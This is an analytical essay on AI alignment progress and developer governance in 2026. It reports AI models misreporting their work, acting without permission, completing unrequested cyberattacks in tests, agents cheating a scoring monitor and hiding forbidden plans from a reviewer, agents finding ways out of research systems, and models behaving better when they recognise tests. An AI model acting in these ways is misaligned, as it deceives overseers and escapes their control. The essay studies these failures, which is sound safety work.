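*Path to Astra* also gives evidence of the influence of alignment work. OpenAI changed how it trained Astra, partly by grading behaviour more carefully, and compared it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One test recreated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, giving the models difficult tasks along with tempting targets that were out of bounds. Without its usual safeguards, Sol went for these targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. In another test, an automatic reviewer blocked an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model so far.

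The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that an outside test by Britain's AI Security Institute gave a very different impression. The institute tested an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI's own tests used different situations, so the two sets of results can both be right. Together they suggest that OpenAI had trained away the failure it knew about more successfully than the general tendency behind it.

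The release also depended on a system of classifiers that monitors Astra's written reasoning and actions, and stops actions that look unauthorised. However, InfoCom reports OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, and Astra was the company's most capable release. OpenAI says that such monitoring can't replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to trigger it. The company went ahead with a safeguard that it expected to weaken over time. This decision counts somewhat against durability, since a company under less pressure might have waited until it could monitor the model better.

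#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Astra's planned successor did worse in alignment tests. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new model was less honest about what it had or hadn't done, went ahead without asking for permission, and sometimes reached for outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI cancelled the release but hopes to put the same base model through more RL and use it for later versions.

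This is the best evidence from the whole period that researchers had authority, because their findings stopped a leading developer from releasing a finished model. The plan to reuse the base model is evidence that they had influence as well, and it suggests that fixing this particular problem didn't require the years of redesign that MIRI feared.

OpenAI's decision to hold the model back is weaker evidence of durability. Altman described it as part of the normal course of business, since the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, so OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to hold it back. OpenAI could also still sell the original Astra, which was less than a month old. Still, Anthropic had released a very strong model the week before, and OpenAI gave up a chance to respond. The hard case would be a model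 that customers love but that fails an alignment test for reasons they would never notice, and no such case has become public.

#### The September pause

On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and, during the pause, had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways out, which the company closed. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

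METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes. The decision to resume training therefore relied partly on OpenAI's own account.

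OpenAI's second pause within three months shows that the first had not solved the problem, but also that the company was willing to stop again. It has since ended live internet access during frontier training. By December it had resumed the large RL run and most of the other work it had paused, but GPT-6.1 Astra was still unreleased as of the last report. Anthropic says it delayed its next pretraining run independently of any safety incident.

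#### What the pauses say about commercial pressure

OpenAI's two general pauses in training lasted 25 days in total. They were expensive, and no law required them. But nearly all the interruptions came after models had done something wrong, often to outsiders. In Soares's scenario, the company has to stop, possibly for months, because its researchers expect a problem that hasn't happened yet.

OpenAI seems to think that strong enough competition could make it less cautious. It cited the competitive disadvantage of the September pause as a reason for common standards, which would keep careful companies from losing ground to others. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accuses the company of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has examined that claim yet, but the record so far suggests that OpenAI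 will accept delays of weeks for safety. It has not had to decide whether it would accept delays of months.

### Staff and computing power

There are hardly any reliable figures on how much developers spend on alignment. Tom's Guide repeats a claim from the film *The AI Doc* that more than 20,000 people work on AGI and fewer than 200 specifically on safety. That would put safety staff at about 1% of the total, but a film is a weak source, and the count depends on who qualifies. Counting gets harder as a company integrates safety work more fully into development, because an engineer who builds monitoring for training runs, for example, does safety work but may not be on a safety team.

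Computing power is a good measure of a company's commitment to alignment work, because researchers can't study frontier models without it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who helped lead the team, resigned in May 2024 and complained that it had struggled to get compute and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI dissolved the team, and *Fortune* reported the same month that, according to people familiar with the matter, the team had never received the promised compute.

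This is the clearest known failure of both access and durability, and it happened despite a public promise. The promise was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered 20% of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount of compute would be only 2% of it.

OpenAI has done more since the summer of 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company was moving resources towards safety, though OpenAI hasn't published how much. The 20% overhead for monitoring is substantial, but it is for catching bad behaviour and doesn't show how much compute goes to research that might prevent it. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, or at least $200 million a year on average, which is small compared with what frontier developers spend on computing power.

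METR already had confidential data on Anthropic's staff and compute for its October assessment. With similar data, the embedded evaluators could improve on these numbers by publishing, every few months, the share of research compute that goes to alignment. Outsiders could then see whether that share falls when a competitor pulls ahead.

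## Whether alignment research can succeed in time

A company can give its alignment researchers its best models and the power to stop a release, and still fail because the researchers have no method that works. Soares's remaining technical items concern whether researchers can find and solve every lethal problem in time, largely without an AGI to study.

Researchers also have to be able to tell when they have succeeded. Soares lists this as a requirement for a developer's bureaucracy, but a bureaucracy can pick out the real solution only if somebody knows how to recognise one.

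### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's "first critical try" is the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. When a method fails on a weaker system, researchers can see what went wrong and try again, but nobody gets another attempt if it fails on this one. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would find out which ideas work within a hundred years.

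Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a lot from weak systems, but he doubts that the lessons will still apply to far more intelligent ones. A weak system has no real option to replace its developers, because the attempt would fail. Researchers can simulate that choice and train the system to reject it, but he expects such training to produce narrow fixes that fail once a far more intelligent system faces the real choice.

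Yudkowsky also expects capabilities to jump at some point, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time. His precedent is human evolution, which selected people for having descendants. People then acquired a lot of new technology very quickly by evolutionary standards, including contraception. He grants that researchers could deliberately provoke the later problems in weaker systems, but they would have to predict all of them, make each one appear, and find solutions that carry over to the dangerous system.

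Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers have to get alignment right on the critical try. But he objects that Yudkowsky often moves from this to a much stronger claim, that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He argues that researchers can build small models of alignment failures and see which methods fix them, as in other fields. However, a developer could still go ahead without solving the problem. Christiano therefore thinks the lack of retries makes the institutional problem vastly harder and the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

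Deception is a useful test case because Yudkowsky used it as his example of a late problem. Lacking better evidence, he guessed that deceiving developers to look aligned might be about the median problem in order of appearance, with around half of the problems first appearing after it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, published by Apollo Research and OpenAI in September 2025, found that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as withholding or distorting relevant information, in 13% of tests.

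o3 was nowhere near able to take over the world, so researchers have had a mild form of the problem to study for some time. This supports Christiano. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because on his rough guess the other half of the problems are still to come, and a superintelligence's deception may have little in common with o3's.

Soares's requirement of "every" is hard to meet even for problems that appear early. If a model does something catastrophic in one session out of 100,000, a developer that runs 10,000 realistic tests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it, but it would occur about 100 times in ten million sessions with users.

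*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), suggests training a model to forecast such failures. It would learn by predicting the failures of each past model from what people knew about its predecessor. Nobody has reported results from such a forecaster, but if it could predict most failures of later models from earlier ones, Christiano's position would look a lot stronger.

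### Bounded misalignment

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, calls the misalignment of current models "bounded", which he finds reassuring. A model given task X may do a narrow, overly literal version of X, or break rules its user obviously cared about in order to finish X. But by and large it doesn't pretend to do X while secretly working towards some unrelated goal Z.

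If that is right, developers can use AI to watch AI. A model with one task and a monitor with another have no common goal Z to conspire for, so the monitor may make mistakes but won't cover for the model. Developers can then improve their chances by adding monitors, and the monitors can be as strong as the model they watch. If each of four monitors misses a violation 20% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all four miss it with probability

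0.2⁴ = 0.16%

Adding more monitors doesn't help if they collude. Even without collusion, copies of one model will probably share some blind spots, so the real figure would be worse than 0.16%.

Barak supports his view by observing that models are already very capable and still don't seem to scheme. He mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Even a summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so it could clearly carry out a long plan. But a model working on a geometry problem has little to gain from deceiving anyone, so its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would behave when deception would help it.

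One objection is that a model that schemed well would look the same as one whose misalignment is bounded. In response, Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training to catch scheming when it first emerges, before the model is good at it. This works if models start out bad at scheming, but Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether dangerous abilities arrive gradually. Barak admits that he hasn't defined bounded misalignment precisely or shown that it is the dominant kind, and he doesn't claim that it will last.

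The break-in at Hugging Face is an awkward case for him. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part, so copies of a model can evidently act together against people's wishes, whether or not they are still pursuing the exercise they were given. A monitor with a separate task might not have joined in. But a developer shouldn't assume that copies will refuse to cooperate with each other just because none of them has a secret long-term plan.

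Bounded misalignment can still end badly when AI systems build their successors. Barak pictures development as a continuous process in which the level of misalignment changes over time, and he thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same. A simple version in discrete steps is

mₙ₊₁ = r × mₙ

where mₙ is the misalignment of generation n and r is the factor by which it changes. Starting from 5%, ten generations with r = 0.8 bring it down to about 0.5%, while ten with r = 1.2 bring it up to about 31%. Barak is optimistic that developers can get misalignment to shrink, and he thinks this takes investment and careful work rather than new discoveries.

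OpenAI's record in 2026 doesn't show whether r is rising or falling, because GPT-6 Astra looked better than its predecessor in OpenAI's own tests but worse in the British institute's. Barak concedes that treating misalignment as one number is a simplification. A developer could reduce every failure it measures from one generation to the next while a failure it doesn't measure grows.

### Research with a score

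Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that the field of AI safety wasn't making real progress on the lethal problems and would not have been able to recognise such progress if it had made any. He thought a billion dollars of funding would have produced mostly noise. Anthropic has since tried to make progress recognisable by giving AI agents problems whose solutions a computer can score.

Its April study, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) summarises, was about weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people may have to teach systems that are smarter than they are. The score is the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

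(student − teacher) / (best possible student − teacher)

A student that does no better than its teacher scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had trained on correct answers scores 1. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 for about $18,000.

The agents had found their methods on a dataset of chat responses. The best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and the second-best made the coding results worse. Anthropic tried one of the top methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, where it gained half a point, which was within the noise. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect they adapted the method badly, but also note that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data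 and models they work with.

#### Ten known failures

The August study was closer to ordinary alignment work. Chen and colleagues picked ten failures that models already show, including deception, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

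A method's score was the geometric mean of the share of the gap it closed on each benchmark, so a method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero. The agents weren't allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities was disqualified.

For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods that the researchers chose for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly still worked when an automated auditor questioned the model over several turns. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. The variety of the tests therefore mattered a lot, and in this study people had chosen the tests.

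The researchers compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between people and agents wasn't fair. The people couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The more interesting finding may be that 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

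A monitor found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or hid the nature of a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the study's reported methods came from a cheating attempt, but these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

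#### A weaker model aligns a stronger one

In the last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The early version had received some training relevant to alignment but had missed most of Anthropic's usual process. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version.

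This is the closest anyone has come to testing the plan of having each generation align the next. It is encouraging that so little data had such a large effect. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced the 65%, which may make its result look better than it is. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which frontier developers do a lot of.

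The experiments also bear on Soares's demand that much of the work happen without an AGI to study. Methods from small models carried over to somewhat larger ones in August, but the one Anthropic tried in production in April did not. A developer that moves up in small steps may only need a method to keep working at the next step, provided nothing important changes abruptly on the way. The study's largest step was a factor of less than five in size, so it provides little evidence about a jump to a system with options that no earlier system had.

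### Research without a score

Much research has no score to optimise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on such research by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how far people can control them, a topic close to alignment. The other was about detecting when the data a model receives has changed. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs and extra computing power. People who had worked on the original papers then reviewed the results as if for a leading conference.

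They rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to their computing environment, and their early hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the ambitious ones within hours, and settled on negative results that their evidence couldn't support. Neither agent started over, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

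The agents already had critical reviews, so better reviewing would not have been enough. Over about fifteen rounds, an AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and claiming less. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, using different software, failed in much the same ways on one of the questions.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. Both developers have since released stronger models. The result is therefore a poor guide to what agents could do by December 2026, but it shows that the same model, Opus 4.8, can do very well at alignment work that has a score and badly at research that doesn't.

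### Many researchers or many years

If AI agents are cheap, a developer can run thousands of them. How much faster the research goes depends on how much of it they can do at the same time. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the speed-up from n workers when a share p of the work can be divided among them:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

If 90% of the work can be divided, 1,000 workers finish about 9.9 times as fast as one, and a million finish just under 10 times as fast. If only half can be divided, no number of workers can double the speed. An AI researcher that thinks faster than a person can also get through the steps that must be done in sequence more quickly, but it can't shorten the experiments between them, which are the fixed part of a developer's time budget.

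Alignment work on a known failure seems to divide well. The August agents could each try a different method and test it with half an hour of training. Sharing results also helped. Without the forum where they read one another's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on sycophancy, compared with 23.3% with it. Each condition was a single run, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if results add up in the way Soares asks for.

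Copies of one model also tend to have the same ideas. In the April study, Wen and colleagues found that nine agents without separate starting points soon converged on a few directions. They did much better when each had its own starting point, even a vague one. The August study found no such benefit from giving agents different human ideas. Nobody knows yet whether this convergence would be a serious problem on a harder question, where the right approach may be one the model rarely thinks of.

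Harder failures will probably leave less room for parallel work. Chen and colleagues expect some to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each experiment slow. If each attempt takes three days and a developer has to learn from it before starting the next, the developer gets 30 attempts in three months. Capability research usually gets feedback sooner, so alignment could keep improving and still fall further behind capabilities.

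A theoretical breakthrough may be the most sequential kind of work, because each step of an argument depends on the one before it. If alignment needs such a breakthrough, cheap AI agents will help mainly by taking care of other work.

### Telling sound solutions from unsound ones

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at Britain's AI Security Institute explain why the missing score matters so much. They assume for the sake of argument that the AIs doing the research are not scheming, and say that automated research could still convince everybody that a badly misaligned system is safe.

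They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy tasks, which don't. Checking whether a program runs correctly is a crisp task. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because more human review won't correct the errors.

Such tasks are central to alignment research. Developers can't safely test how a system behaves when it could do great harm, so they have to measure something else, such as its honesty in ordinary tests, and judge how well that predicts the behaviour they can't test. They then have to combine many such judgements into an estimate of overall risk.

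#### Evidence that fails together

Combining the evidence is harder than it looks. In an invented case, a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that its new system is scheming. It runs ten studies, each of which an honest system would certainly pass and a scheming one would pass half the time. If the studies are independent, a scheming system has a 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, chance of passing all ten, so if the system passes them all, the chance that it is scheming also falls to about 0.1%.

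Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems work, and that there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies would clear anything. A scheming system then passes all ten with probability

0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.2 ≈ 20%

and the chance that the system is scheming is still about 17%. Another hundred studies of the same kind would hardly change it. Each study may be perfectly good on its own terms, and the error lies only in treating them as independent.

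Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents that do research to make this worse. Agents with the same training share assumptions, and they can produce far more studies than people can read. Their mistakes may also differ from human ones. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Most worryingly, developers train agents on human approval, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

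Human researchers have the same problem to some degree. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory. They had time to correct this mistake, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful system is safe may deploy it before anyone finds the error.

This argument depends on how much a developer can still learn after deployment. If systems improve gradually, a mistaken assessment of one generation might lead to an accident that people survive and learn from, as happened several times in 2026. But Bowkis and colleagues are right about the system that leaves no time for correction, and nobody can say in advance which system that will be.

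#### Models that recognise a test

Measurements of a model's behavior become less reliable when the model detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. On tests unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, a large apparent improvement.

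But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers checked whether this mattered and found that the models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were in a test. Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the models getting better at noticing tests.

A simple calculation shows how much this can weaken the evidence. Say that a misaligned model recognises a test with probability r and then behaves perfectly. If it doesn't recognise the test, the test exposes it with probability d. An aligned model always passes. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is misaligned by

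1 − d(1 − r)

If d = 0.9 and the model never recognises tests, the factor is 0.1, and a developer that started with a 50% estimate of misalignment can lower it to about 9%. If the model recognises 80% of tests, the factor is 0.82, and the estimate falls only to 45%. These numbers are also invented. Repeating the test helps only if the model sometimes fails to recognise it, and a model that recognises one test of a given kind will probably recognise the next.

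When a model notices that it is being tested, the developer learns less from the result, though noticing does not by itself make the model misaligned. Developers have few good remedies. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made their larger models more aware of being tested, which at least avoids making the problem worse. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents about the evaluation, partly because they think hiding it from capable models is becoming infeasible. Developers can also read a model's reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, as long as the reasoning stays readable and honest.

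#### Whether checking is easier

Christiano's principle that checking is easier than inventing seems to hold where a solution has a measurable target. People could not have tried the August agents' 1,601 methods in the same time, but a program scored them automatically, and tests that the agents hadn't seen exposed most of the ways a good score could mislead. Checking was easy because people had already decided what to measure, which was the difficult part. Anthropic draws a similar conclusion from its April study and expects the bottleneck in alignment research to move from having ideas to evaluating them.

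The case studies offer some hope for research without a score, because the AI reviewer was better at finding faults in the papers than the agents were at avoiding them. If AI reviewers can reliably tell good research from bad, developers could train agents to satisfy them, and progress might be quick. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Kirgis and colleagues would have to test the AI reviewer on good papers too to find out whether it can tell the difference.

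Checking a proposal is hardest when it relies on ideas that the checker doesn't have. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner. People in the thirteenth century could have studied its complete design without understanding why cold air comes out, because they didn't know the physics. They could still have switched it on and felt the air, but a developer can't safely check a superintelligence that way.

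Proposed methods for making such judgements easier are known as scalable oversight. In debate, one of these methods, two AI systems argue about a claim until their disagreement comes down to a single step that a person can judge. This would extend Christiano's principle to arguments that nobody could check as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues argue that some of the small steps will still need judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weak model is to a strong one. They also argue that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain answers that depend on one another, as in the case of the ten studies.

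Developers can find out whether scalable oversight works without a superintelligence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using questions that experts can judge easily but laypeople can't. Laypeople would try to answer them with help from AI systems, and researchers would check their answers against the experts'. An AI system could also plant errors in a body of research for others to find. If people caught most of the errors they couldn't have found alone, even when several studies shared the same flaw, developers would have much better reason to trust AI systems with the part of alignment research that no program can score.

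## Command, security and cohesion inside a developer

A sound alignment method helps only if the company that has it decides to use it and stops less careful people from taking its models. Soares's organisational conditions address this and closely match a document that Yudkowsky wrote in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would need. At the time, Yudkowsky thought no project worth joining existed. His colleagues published the text in 2022, when Bensinger still knew of no project that came close to its standards.

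### Six dimensions of adequacy

Yudkowsky rates a project on six dimensions. He uses several grades but mostly cares whether the project is adequate. The middle column describes the grade just below adequate.

| Dimension | Not yet adequate | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | A contract gives control of the technology to researchers who understand alignment, not to the board | Every director understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders could erase the disks if it suddenly decided to publish the AI |
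| Research closure | One group inside the project keeps its methods secret, with the leaders' approval | Everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their own work requires |
| Operational security | Staff encrypt files and sign confidentiality agreements, so an amateur thief would fail | Even a major government would need an unusual effort to steal the technology unnoticed. Staff pass government-style screening, and the AGI runs in a guarded room without outside connections |
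| Commitment to the common good | Leaders openly favour a good future for everyone | Leaders aim in the long run for what humanity would want on reflection, and until then put avoiding harm ahead of their own bright ideas |
| Alignment mindset | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort | The project treats building AGI as mostly a matter of aligning it, under a technical leader with deep understanding and almost unlimited authority |
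| Resources | The project can reach an unusual goal a year or more before everyone else | The project has a two-year lead, and rivals couldn't obviously close it by trying |

These standards come from a scenario Yudkowsky expects, in which the leading project spends at least a year with an AGI that it can't yet align well enough to use. During that time, anyone with a copy could remove the safeguards, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

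A project without closure or security would lose control of its technology in that year, and its caution would no longer protect anyone. Without trustworthy command, a board could order a careful team to go ahead. Secrecy doesn't help a project that lacks the alignment mindset, because its developers will still get the system wrong. If a project doesn't have enough resources, a less careful rival builds the technology first.

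Commitment to the common good matters because, in Yudkowsky's view, the operators of the first aligned AGI could prevent extinction and still block a good future for everyone. He expects that AGI to be too weak to defend anyone against a superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep a veto over everything other people did with AGI. He thinks a universe in which nearly all sentient beings lack rights, because somebody on Earth once decided that digital people weren't real, could be much worse than an empty one.

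Mergers don't average out these qualities. If a project with strict secrecy joins one with lax secrecy, the combined project is lax.

Yudkowsky considers the alignment mindset the hardest of the six dimensions to obtain, because people who lack it can't recognise it in others. He wrote that a new project would essentially have to trust him or Soares, or possibly Christiano, to judge it. A standard that only two or three people can apply is nearly useless to a board or a government. The other five dimensions are easier for an outsider to check.

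How many of the other measures a developer needs depends on whether a single stolen copy would be fatal. In Christiano's view, a stolen model is dangerous only if it can overcome the defences around it, so a leak would be serious but perhaps not fatal. Lower standards might then be enough, though the developer would still lose time with every leak.

### How leaks shorten a lead

A thief who copies a model's weights immediately erases the developer's lead over the thief for that generation of models, although the thief still needs chips to run the model and skilled people to improve it.

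When only ideas leak, the rival still has to train its own model. Yudkowsky guessed that with a careful project's key insights, a careless one might need only 10% of the labour to build an AGI that nobody could align. The effect on the lead is smaller if computing power matters too. Let L be the lead, h the share of catching up that consists of finding better methods, and a the share of those methods that leaks. The lead that remains is

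L × (1 − h × a)

Researchers at the AI Futures Project guess that 47% of algorithmic progress would leak even from guarded data centres, mainly because staff remember the methods when they go home. With h = 0.5, this leakage would shorten a four-month lead to about 3.1 months. A developer that can use three quarters of its lead for alignment would then have 2.3 months instead of 3.

A secret is also more likely to leak when more people know it. If each person has a 0.1% chance of passing it on in a given year, the chance that nobody does so that year is 37% with 1,000 people and 90% with 100. This is an argument for telling staff only what they need to know, though doing so leaves fewer people who understand the whole system well enough to notice a problem.

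Information about a model can leak without a disloyal employee, because selling access to the model always reveals something about how it behaves. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material.

### Who can overrule the chief executive

#### OpenAI

The best test of command so far was at OpenAI. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many of them had been about to sell shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

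The board had clear legal power, but it could not get rid of a chief executive whom the staff would follow, because it could not replace the staff.

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can replace the for-profit company's directors, although it held only about 26% of the shares at the time. The foundation's safety and security committee can stop a release. Under commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the company's directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety decisions. These safeguards were weaker in practice than on paper because nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would mostly have been overruling their own decisions.

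#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two groups that keep control away from ordinary investors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder who stays has one vote on how to use that share, so Dario Amodei can't use it alone.

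The trust cannot directly dismiss the CEO, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It elects four of the seven directors, enough to outvote the rest, but it would have to either persuade those four to dismiss him or replace them with people who would.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's rules formally allow something close to what happened at OpenAI, where staff who sided with the chief executive defeated the board meant to control him. The arrangement at least gives employees a say, and they might refuse to side with the founders.

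Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Running a drug company is relevant experience, since drug companies have to show that their products are safe before selling them, but it falls far short of Yudkowsky's demand that every director understand the difficulty of alignment.

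#### The effect of selling shares

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Public shareholders can't outvote the founders or the trust, so the sale affects the company's incentives more than who formally controls it.

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. About $70 billion of this falls due within 12 months. The company had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and received roughly $79 billion more from the share sale. Together these would cover the next year's commitments three times over, so it could probably afford a pause of several months.

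The longer-term commitments are a bigger problem. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take in about $68 billion a year and need 13 years of revenue to pay for everything it has promised to buy. It therefore depends on rapid growth, and probably on much better models.

Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Anthropic has also warned investors that its mission may lead it to delay or give up profitable opportunities. But Mowshowitz finds less willingness to make sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. He reads it to mean that Anthropic won't slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI.

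The founders' own wealth also depends on the share price. Amodei's roughly 245 million shares were worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost him $2 billion on paper. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their incentive to protect the share price, though wanting to give away more is also a reason to want a high price. Trustees with no financial stake are useful for this reason, if they are willing to act against the founders.

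#### Other developers

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so neither the directors nor the other shareholders can overrule him for long. The board committees in the White House accord are supposed to be independent and to hear from internal and outside evaluators, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. The committees would know more than most directors do now, but the accord doesn't give them the power to stop anything.

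### Security against theft

In 2024, the research organisation RAND defined five security levels for model weights, according to the attackers that a developer can probably keep out:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional criminals looking for an easy target.
- **Level 3:** organised crime groups and disloyal insiders.
- **Level 4:** the routine operations of the most capable state agencies.
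- **Level 5:** the same agencies when the theft is a top priority for them.

Yudkowsky's adequate project, which a major government can't steal from without unusual effort, would be at about level 4. RAND thought that developers couldn't yet reach level 5 and would need years and government help to do so.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it adopted new protections meant to stop most criminals and other non-state groups. It explicitly excluded sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers, so it claimed somewhat less than security level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends level 4 for AI that can fully automate AI research. No frontier developer has publicly demonstrated that it meets that level, although Anthropic's acceleration suggests that such AI may not be far off.

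An insider may need little skill to steal a developer's secrets. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI data centres into a notes application, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his personal account. He did this for about a year while he was setting up a company in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding took designs rather than a model, but Google's computer security is among the best of any company in the world.

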